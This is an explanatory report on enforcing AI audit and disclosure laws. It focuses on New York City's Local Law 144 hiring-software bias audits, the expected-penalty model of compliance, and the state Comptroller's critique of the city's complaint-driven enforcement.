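# Enforcing AI audit and disclosure laws: inspections, lawsuits, whistleblower awards and escalating penalties

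## How the threat of enforcement produces compliance

Algorithmic audit and disclosure laws require companies to have their software examined, or to publish facts about it, so that outsiders can judge systems they cannot inspect. New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. California requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act requires a similar summary from makers of general-purpose models. Governments have long used the same approach for food labels, factory emissions and company accounts.

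Passing such a law does not by itself produce audits or disclosures. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies there, concluded in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective". The city uses complaint-driven enforcement, in which an agency acts mainly when someone reports a violation. Whether this can work depends largely on what companies expect to happen if they ignore the law. Economists have had a simple model of that expectation since the 1960s.

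### Disclosing, being audited and meeting a standard

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish or hand over specified information. An audit mandate is a legal duty to have a system or record examined, usually by an outside party, against set criteria. Both differ from a duty to meet a standard, such as a cap on factory emissions, because a company can comply even if the results are bad. Local Law 144 requires an audit and publication of the results but sets no pass mark. An employer can therefore comply with this particular law by publishing audit figures that show its software heavily favours one group. Using the software without an audit breaks the law even if the software is perfectly fair.

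A company with a sound product can still have reasons to skip the audit. The audit costs money, and the company may not know that its product is sound until the audit is done. Publishing the results then makes them available to anyone who might sue under a different law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers under the New York law, estimates that the fines for ignoring it have a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and that discrimination cases can cost much more. Employers therefore have a strong incentive towards what the study calls "deliberate ignorance". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in California. A developer that fully describes its training data may be giving evidence to copyright owners, and may rationally prefer the smaller risk of disclosing nothing.

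One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from some of the liability created by disclosing their own violations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes reduced penalties or immunity for companies that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases.

A vendor can also meet demands for documentation while its product remains unsafe. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI vendor that chooses separately how open to auditing it will be and how much harm it will prevent. The vendor supplies only the minimum documentation that buyers demand. In their numerical example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing, and preventing all of it would be best for society. When customers find it hard to switch vendors and nobody audits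 independently, the vendor cuts the risk only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. The figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that published documents are weak evidence of a safe product.

### The expected penalty

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. He used "crime" broadly, to include tax evasion and white-collar violations. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

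For a company that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, the rule shortens to one line:

comply if *c* < *p* × *f*

Here *c* is the cost of compliance, including any lawsuits that disclosure invites, *p* is the probability of punishment and *f* is its size. The product *p* × *f* is the expected penalty. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the penalty for skipping it is $150,000. The audit is worth buying only if the company thinks the probability of punishment is above about 13%.

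In this simple form, doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *f*. Catching and convicting people takes police and courts, whereas a larger fine costs society almost nothing. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. He also noted that people with judicial experience tend to think certainty of punishment matters more than severity. In the model, this is true only if offenders like taking risks; cautious offenders respond more to a larger fine.

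*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a recent version of the rule, in which a company compares its cost of complying with *p* × (*F* + *L*), where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the fine and *L* is a further loss. The paper treats detection as a stronger deterrent than the fine. The formula supports this whenever *L* is above zero, because *p* multiplies both the fine and the further loss, so raising *p* by a given percentage increases the expected penalty more than raising *F* by the same percentage.

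Enormous fines are rarely available in any case. The training-data law will probably be enforced through a California statute that, as Shen and colleagues point out, caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of bills on labelling AI-generated content, found that some bills set a fee per violation, either fixed or rising with the number of violations, some borrow the penalties of existing statutes, and a few specify no consequence. For those few, *f* is zero, at least as the bill is written, and better detection alone would add no legal penalty.

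US wage law has the same problem on a larger scale. *Do US Firms Have an Incentive to Comply with the FLSA and the NLRA* (Stansbury 2021) applies the expected-penalty model to the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules. Most firms that violate the Act pay relatively small penalties, so the law can deter them only if they think they are very likely to be caught. Criminal prosecution adds little deterrence. Between 2005 and 2016, the Labor Department identified nearly 3,000 wilful violations, and courts convicted ten offenders under the minimum-wage and overtime provisions.

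### Four steps between a violation and a penalty

When an agency waits for complaints, *p* is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the step before. Someone has to notice the violation. That person has to complain, the agency has to investigate, and the agency then has to prove its case. Take an invented example in which the chances are 10%, 10%, 50% and 50%:

10% × 10% × 50% × 50% = 0.25%

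If a company that skips a $20,000 audit has a 1-in-400 chance of being penalized, a $150,000 penalty has an expected cost of $375, so it deters the company about as much as a certain $375 charge would. The penalty would have to exceed $8 million before the audit cost less than the expected penalty.

The agency directly controls only the investigation and the proof. If it investigated every complaint and won every case, *p* would rise to 1% and the expected penalty would quadruple to $1,500, still far below the price of the audit. Most of the deterrence in this example is lost because few violations ever come to the agency's attention.

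A 10% chance of complaining to a government agency is high by the standards of American workplaces. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed retail and food-service workers and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards. Of those, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency. Weil and colleagues link the silence to fear of retaliation. Union members complained to government at eight times the rate of non-members. Weil also describes a free-rider problem in a chapter on workplace institutions. Enforcing a workplace rule is a public good, so the person who complains bears the risk while colleagues share the benefit.

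Large numbers of victims can partly make up for this. If 100 workers at one firm suffer the same violation and each independently has a 1.4% chance of reporting it, the chance that an agency receives at least one report is about 76%. But this assumes that every worker can see the violation. Underpaid workers can check their pay slips, but thousands of rejected job applicants may produce no reports if none of them can tell whether software ranked them.

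Complaints are a poor guide to where violations occur. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared complaint rates with actual compliance with wage and safety laws across industries. Underlying conditions explained a relatively small share of complaint activity. An agency that sends inspectors where complaints arise may therefore miss many of the workplaces with the worst records.

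### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress supervises federal agencies, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, Congress looks for problems itself. *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Magazinnik, gives the examples of reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. With a fire alarm, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and standing in court, and relies on them to monitor the agencies. According to this theory, legislators prefer fire alarms because somebody else pays for the monitoring and because alarms direct attention to matters that constituents care about. A city agency with a small staff has much the same reasons to rely on complaints.

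Alarms work only under certain conditions. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) describes an alarm as a readily perceived, reliable notice of bad performance that requires almost nothing of the overseer. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) adds that an alarm needs an informed third party, who then also has an opportunity to mislead. The bias can be subtle. In one line of work that Cameron and Gordon review, clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when the official wrongly grants one. In another, the overseer learns to ignore a sentinel who raises the alarm too often. If nobody can easily check a claim, the accused can dismiss it as fake.

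Unpaid wages and black smoke from a chimney meet these conditions reasonably well, but hiring software mostly does not. Rejected applicants don't see their own scores, other applicants' scores or how much weight the employer gave them. Anyone can see that an employer's website has no audit, but the employer may not use any software that the law covers. Training data is even harder to check. Shen and colleagues note that querying a finished model cannot establish whether people consented to the use of their data, and that data workers or vendors who know a developer's statements are false may have to prompt the check.

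Millions of people can buy a food without noticing that its label is wrong. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, an error shoppers could not detect by taste. According to Shen and colleagues, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless abandoned random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

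Patrols cost more, but their chance of catching a fault rises quickly over repeated audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 internal controls each year and recognizes a faulty one 80% of the time. The auditor then has a 32% chance of finding any given fault in one audit (0.8 × 8/20) and a 69% chance over three. An auditor who recognizes faults more reliably, or who checks the riskiest controls first, does better with the same number of visits.

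### Four alternatives to waiting for complaints

An agency-initiated inspection is one that the agency starts without a complaint, whether at random, on a schedule or based on risk. The chance of an inspection therefore depends on the rate the agency sets rather than on someone noticing a possible violation and complaining.

A private right of action lets affected people sue a violator themselves, even if the agency decides not to investigate. Someone still has to notice the violation and think it worth a lawsuit.

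A whistleblower award is a payment, usually a share of the penalty, to a person whose information leads to a successful case. In a *qui tam* lawsuit, a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. Awards give employees and contractors who already know about a violation a reason to report it.

An enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion and warnings and moves to heavier sanctions if violations continue. It mainly raises *f*, because a company that ignores the first warning faces a larger penalty the next time.

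### What the model leaves out

Companies care about more than fines. A missing audit can embarrass an employer, and the expected-penalty rule can include that embarrassment in the further loss *L*. But reputational harm, like a complaint, requires somebody to notice the violation. Burnat and Davidson draw on earlier economic work in which audiences reward the responsible conduct they can see, so visible gestures crowd out effort they can't see. Concern for reputation is likely to do more to make companies publish audits, where outsiders know which companies must publish, than to improve the quality of those audits.

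Professional norms also matter, because many lawyers and personnel managers see following rules as their job, whatever the odds of punishment. Some companies may therefore buy a $20,000 audit even when the expected penalty is only $375. Becker allowed for this by including "law-abidingness" in a catch-all variable, along with factors like legal income. As a result, the model is better at predicting how behaviour shifts when *p* or *f* changes than how many companies comply to begin with.

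Some companies do not weigh the risk of a penalty because they have not heard of the law. *Null Compliance* lists this as a possible explanation for a missing audit. A bigger fine has no effect on an employer who does not know it exists, but a letter from the agency might be enough to bring about compliance. Even informed companies act on their own estimate of the chance of being penalized, which can be far from the true chance when an agency has brought few cases.

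Enforcement also uses resources. Becker set out to minimise the combined loss from offences, policing and punishment, and doing so generally leaves some offences undetected. The trade-off can be sharp for disclosure laws, since a violation such as a missing web page may do little direct harm. Shen and colleagues warn that securing compliance with disclosure rules can draw an agency's resources away from policing more harmful practices.

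## New York City's hiring-audit law and the audits employers published

Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and after two delays the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted in the next sixteen months. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them software vendors that the law does not cover.

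### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Before using the tool, the employer must post on its website a summary of the latest audit and the date it began using the tool.

At least ten business days before using an AEDT, employers must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets employers give this notice on their careers page, in a job posting, or by mail or email. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

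The law covers jobs done full or part time at a New York City office, and remote jobs attached to such an office. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees under consideration for promotion. An employer can therefore use unaudited software to search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply.

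The law places the whole duty on employers rather than on the vendors that built the software. The city has power over employers within its borders, but most vendors are elsewhere. Employers mostly rent their software and often cannot see how it works.

An auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors need no approval from DCWP. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. They learned that some employers had audited their tools in-house, reasoning that another department counted as independent. DCWP's final rule appears to forbid this, since it disqualifies the employer's own staff.

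The penalty is at most $500 each for a first violation and any others on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later violation. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer fined $1,500 a day for a year would owe $547,500, the theoretical maximum given in *Null Compliance*. The actual maximum could be higher, because the law does not make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant. If each applicant who receives no notice counts as a separate violation, an employer could owe up to $500,000 for a posting with 1,000 applicants, even if all the violations fell on one day.

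### Which software the law covers

Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The software must use machine learning or a similar statistical technique to produce a simplified output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. That output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rule, it does so if the employer:

- relies on the output alone;
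- considers it alongside other criteria but gives it more weight than any other single criterion; or
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer needs an audit if it gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and gives an interview and a work sample 30% each, because the score outweighs each of the others. If it weights all three equally, it needs no audit, even though the software is the same. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that a hiring manager may pay most attention to the score whatever the official weights are, and that it is unclear how anyone would find out.

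*Null Compliance* found no product on the market that fully replaces human judgement in hiring, so the law's coverage depends almost entirely on the meaning of "substantially assist". DCWP narrowed that meaning while drafting the rule. The first draft, in September 2022, also covered outputs that employers used to "modify" conclusions reached on other grounds, which might have included a score that only slightly influenced a recruiter. The second draft removed the word "modify". However, DCWP later widened the technical definition by removing a condition about how developers had refined the software.

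Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the second draft. Vendors and hiring platforms generally found the law too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Several auditors made a similar complaint in interviews, and those who knew how the law came about blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers.

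Some employers seem unsure whether the law covers their tools. One posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool. Others assured applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools. That alone does not exempt a tool, because the law also covers one whose score carries more weight than any other factor.

### What a bias audit calculates

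Gerchick and colleagues illustrate the main calculation with a simple case. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, so for women it is:

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

The men's ratio is 1.0. The auditor repeats the calculation for each race and ethnicity group, and then for combinations such as Asian women or Black men.

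Under the four-fifths rule, US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The women in the example are exactly at this threshold. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a lower ratio may have a lawful justification, such as a test of skills the job requires, and an employer with a higher ratio can still face a claim.

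Because the city law sets no pass mark, DCWP states in its guidance that the law requires no specific action from employers, whatever the audit shows. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers claims under the city's anti-discrimination law to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Ratios for small groups can swing widely. DCWP's rule includes a sample audit of software that screened 2,571 applicants. The ratio for women as a whole is 0.979. Of the 23 ratios, only the one for Native American or Alaska Native women, 0.789, is below 0.8. The software selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

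The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they justify the omission and still publish the group's numbers. In the sample audit, this would remove the only ratio below the threshold. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, auditors used the exemption to omit 20% of all impact ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

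For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs, which may be far from the median. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but an employer interviews only the top 20 people, of whom 14 are men and 6 are women. The official impact ratio is 1.0, but the same ratio calculated from interview rates is 0.43.

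### The first count

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices in October and November 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers assigned them a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top 100 internship providers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers checked what they found.

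The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. The researchers learned of two audits only when they wrote to employers after the search. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The list also included employers that a pilot search had already found posting audits, which if anything raises the count.

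Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used software that the law covers, so 14 out of 267 can't be read as a compliance rate of 5%. If 20 did, the 14 audits would mean that 70% had posted one, and if 200 did, the figure would be 7%. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never covered by it, a problem the researchers call null compliance.

They list seven possible explanations for an unsuccessful search. The employer may use no AEDT, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notice by email or post, or put the documents where searchers did not find them. Or it may have a finished audit and have chosen not to publish it. An employer that uses a covered tool while looking for an auditor or withholding a finished audit is breaking the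 law, but searchers cannot tell it from a law-abiding employer with no AEDT by looking at their websites.

The researchers also surveyed employers, sending 387 follow-up emails, and 26 completed the survey. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied an audit. The third used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law changed what at least one employer did. The 26 may not be typical, and there was no way to check their answers. An employer that believes itself exempt may have no hiring software, or may have interpreted the three-part test in its own favor.

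Even the published documents were of little use to applicants. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and they struggled to tell bias audits from privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits. Of the documents they thought might be bias audits, 31% actually were bias audits. None of the audits contained enough information to help an applicant decide whether to apply. No law requires employers to publish the same ratios for human recruiters, so applicants could not compare them with the software either.

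### Audits that employers paid for and withheld

Of the 386 impact ratios that *Null Compliance* counted in the early audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many AEDTs on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several audit firms also reported that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

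One employer took its audit down before the students began their search. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer did not reply to the researchers. It may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

An employer has a good reason to keep a poor audit result private. Local Law 144 requires employers to post figures on their websites that the EEOC would normally have to pursue a discrimination complaint to obtain. The audit uses the same equations as an adverse impact investigation. *Null Compliance* suggests that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city law is less risky than publishing evidence for a lawsuit.

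A small chance of a lawsuit is enough to produce this result. In the earlier invented example, a missing audit has an expected penalty of $375. If posting a ratio of 0.6 adds a 1% chance of a discrimination case that costs $1 million, posting has an expected cost of $10,000, so an employer that considers only money will withhold the audit.

One reason employers pay for an audit is that they don't know the ratios until the auditor has calculated them. They can then post a good result or hide a bad one. Employers may also want the information for themselves. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the work gave each client a single document describing its AI system and got companies talking about how they used AI. Several auditors also sold advice on data management or forthcoming AI laws, and two found this more lucrative than helping with the audit alone.

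If employers publish selectively, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are across the market. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, 60 get a poor result and only the other 40 publish. Every published audit will then look fair. But favorable published audits cannot prove that employers withheld poor ones, because employers with fairer tools may be more willing to commission an audit, or some of the measurements may be wrong.

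The interviews give some support to the last possibility. One auditor said DCWP's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a bad-faith auditor could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split based on the US population. DCWP prohibits inferred data of this kind. Auditors also had trouble getting data from vendors, sometimes because of non-disclosure agreements between the vendor and the employer.

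### What 116 audits contain

The software did worse in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled. Their 44 reports contain 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or types of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race and ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

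This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386, because that figure is a count of individual ratios, while the other study's is a count of audits with at least one low ratio. DCWP's sample audit has one low ratio out of 23, or about 4%, but the whole audit would be included in the second kind of count. Many organisations did publish unfavourable figures, so selective publication is at most a partial explanation. Some may have judged a low ratio harmless because it concerned a very small group, or because the data came from many employers.

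The collection includes audits for roughly ten companies in the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, or about 2% of them. According to an industry report, more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, which often has automated features. The gap may reflect some violations, but it can't be used to count them, because some of these companies may not hire in New York City and others may use the software only in ways that fall outside the three-part test.

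Missing data makes the published ratios much less certain than they look. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Auditors leave them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, the software selected *s* of them, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between:

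*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unrecorded applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the software rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women were selected. If there were also 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40/120, or 33%, and as high as 60/120, or 50%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0. An audit would report it as 0.8.

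Under these assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all come from one group. If they have the same demographic mix as the applicants whose details are known, the share falls to 28%, though the researchers doubt that assumption too. Both figures measure how many results the missing data leaves in doubt, not how many tools discriminate.

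Some audits also reveal little about the tool because they used test data instead of records of real applicants. Auditors are supposed to do this only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In one case, the scores of the fake applicants came from a random-number function. Random scores tend to favour no group, even if the real software does. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

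Three quarters of the reports used real records, though not necessarily those of the employer that posted the audit. The rule lets employers pool their data if each one contributes its own records or has never used the tool. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Audits from four employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include some identical results.

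DCWP could check for two other defects by reading what employers published, without access to the software. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under DCWP's definition because the highest rate is always the denominator. In 86%, the researchers could not find the date the organisation first used the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew sweeping conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

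Employers and auditors often posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the earlier results. The researchers saved permanent copies but had to drop one report that disappeared from its website before they archived it. The city has no public register that would preserve the originals.

Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, of which 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. For the other 12, the organisations' websites do not show whether they stopped using the tool, put the new audit somewhere harder to find, or kept using the tool without a new audit.

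## How New York City handled complaints under the hiring-audit law

DCWP relies mainly on the public to report violations of Local Law 144. An applicant who suspects that an employer used unaudited software can complain through the city's website or its 311 hotline. If the complaint reaches DCWP, the agency can investigate and seek a fine. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office examined how this worked between July 2023, when enforcement began, and June 2025. They concluded that DCWP had not designed or implemented an effective enforcement system, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

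### From a rejected applicant to the hotline

Applicants need a reason to suspect a problem before they can complain. Employers that follow the notice rule tell applicants about the software in advance, but those that ignore the law altogether probably don't, so the people with the strongest grounds for complaint may be the least likely to complain.

Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), a candidate can write to an employer and ask what type of data its hiring tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The employer must answer within 30 days unless the information is already on its website. But the law doesn't give candidates a right to see their scores, and candidates who don't know about the tool have no reason to write.

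In July, New York City told workers that they could file complaints anonymously and that employers may not retaliate (New York City, 2026). That can reassure an employee who knows that her schedule or pay is wrong, but it is little use to an applicant who can't tell what the employer did. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state auditors found no explicit instructions on the city's website for complaints about hiring software.

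The auditors also made test calls to 311, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of them never reached DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and one told a caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so its complaint count probably leaves out some people who tried to complain. Cunningham and Witt say DCWP had not checked whether 311 was capturing these complaints.

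The 75% figure comes from test calls, perhaps a small number of them, and does not apply to complaints filed online. Still, losing complaints makes an already unlikely penalty less likely. The earlier invented example, in which an employer had a 1-in-400 chance of a penalty, assumed that every complaint reached the agency. If three quarters never reach it, the chance falls to 1 in 1,600, and the expected cost of a $150,000 penalty falls from $375 to about $94. Even if the hotline forwarded every complaint correctly, the expected cost would be only $375, far less than the $20,000 audit in that example.

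### What DCWP did with its cases

DCWP received very few complaints about hiring tools in the two years. According to Timko and Schmidt, its records often omitted what a complaint was about or how it ended, and many complaints were unresolved or inadequately reviewed. These gaps make it hard to tell what share of complaints had any result.

DCWP also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. No tribunal has ruled on these, and several may involve the same company, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But even if only a third of the potential problems were real violations, DCWP would have missed most of the violations among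 the companies it chose to check.

A more careful reading would have helped, but DCWP's choice of companies would still have limited the review. DCWP took the 32 from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, which had identified companies with published audits. This left out any employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing, so DCWP could judge the quality of published audits but not count the employers that had skipped the audit.

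Lack of expertise was part of the problem. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, who then led DCWP, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination. The law had passed in the final weeks of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, which she said provided no new resources to fill the gap.

DCWP could also have got help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had advised it on its rules. Cunningham and Witt describe an arrangement for the office to help evaluate tools and compliance, but DCWP largely failed to use this help when deciding whether software was covered or whether an employer had broken the law. DLA Piper reports that DCWP also did not use its own formal "Enforcement Workbook". A tight budget is a weaker explanation for not consulting colleagues who have agreed to help than for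 not hiring data scientists, although consulting them takes staff time too.

### From a finding to a fine

To seek a penalty, DCWP serves the employer with a notice of violation. The employer can admit the violation or contest it at a hearing, and can lose by default if it does not respond in time. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order the employer to comply.

The Rules of the City of New York, in their *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule*, set the fine at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Since every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, the total can grow quickly. Suppose DCWP proves 15 days of use and charges each day as a further violation:

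$375 + $1,350 + (13 × $1,500) = $21,225

This is already more than the $20,000 audit. The schedule can also be read more leniently, so that the higher fines apply only to employers that have previously admitted a violation, settled a case or lost one. Even then, the minimum fine is $500 for each violation after the first day, and the total would pass $20,000 on day 41. For an employer that uses its software all year, the fines are large enough to matter if DCWP brings a case and can prove the dates.

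New York City rarely handled complaints under the hiring-audit law. Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors found few enforcement actions and too little detail about them, and that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had not followed up to make sure employers fixed the problems.

### Whether DCWP needs a complaint

Local Law 144 sets fines and lets the city go to court, but it has no rule on how an investigation should begin. It does not give DCWP the power to investigate, or require a complaint before DCWP can act. Someone who read only this law could easily conclude that the agency has to wait for a complaint.

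Section 2203 of the New York City Charter, the city's basic law, lets DCWP's commissioner serve subpoenas and conduct investigations "in response to complaints or upon his or her own initiative". These powers apply to the commissioner's functions under the charter, which include enforcing the city's labour laws. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022) cites the same subdivision of the charter as the agency's authority to write the Local Law 144 rules. That subdivision therefore probably also lets DCWP investigate whether employers follow the rules, though an employer might argue that a law about hiring software is not a labour law.

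The Comptroller's auditors also concluded that DCWP is allowed to look for violations without waiting for complaints. The agency had therefore chosen to rely on complaints, and it could change that policy without new legislation.

Employers can challenge a subpoena in court. Mondaq's *The Subpoena Power of the NYC Department of Consumer Affairs*, which uses DCWP's former name, describes cases in which judges looked for a factual basis. One court did not require probable cause but did want "more than isolated or rare complaints by disgruntled customers". By that reasoning, one applicant's suspicion might be a weaker basis for a subpoena than DCWP's own research, such as finding an employer that advertises its use of automated scoring but has no audit on its website.

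DCWP starts many checks in other fields. Samuel Levine told the City Council in March (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026) that the agency had conducted more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the previous year. Not all of that experience carries over to hiring software. An inspector can test a shop's scales on the spot, but can't learn from visiting a personnel office how much weight managers gave to the software's score. DCWP would have to ask for records, interview recruiters and watch the software being used.

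### Few complaints and few violations

Mayuga told the Council in June 2025 that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints about Local Law 144 and would continue its "education-first approach". She described public hearings, roundtables with auditors and business groups, and notices to community organisations, but the Comptroller's auditors found minimal outreach. Both accounts may be right, because DCWP did much of the work Mayuga described while it was writing the rules or soon afterwards, and Cunningham and Witt report that the agency did not keep it up.

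In its reply to the audit, DCWP said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited.

A low number of complaints is weak support for that view. The number DCWP receives depends on how many people violations affect, what share of them complain and what share of the complaints reach the agency. Suppose employers screen 20,000 applicants unlawfully, one in 1,000 complains and a quarter of the complaints reach DCWP. The agency receives five. It would also receive five if employers screened 200,000 applicants unlawfully but only one in 10,000 complained.

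In a survey by Weil and colleagues, only about one in 70 workers who had experienced a violation complained to a government agency. Rejected applicants usually have less evidence of a violation, so their complaint rate is probably even lower.

None of this proves that violations are common, since many employers may not use software the law covers. Research into why so few people complain would help settle the question, as would checking employers that nobody has complained about.

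The Comptroller recommended both, and DCWP declined both. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the auditors had identified, but said it might look at some of them.

DCWP did accept substantial changes. It agreed to write clearer instructions for complaints, train staff across its divisions and track each complaint from arrival to outcome. It also promised to consult the technology office, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. These steps should make it more likely that a complaint leads to a proper investigation, but they do little for applicants who don't know to complain because they never learn that software was involved.

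DCWP also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their bias audits each year. This could identify employers that publish one audit and then stop, as 12 of the organisations that posted reports in 2023 may have done. But it will miss employers that have never published an audit unless DCWP searches for them.

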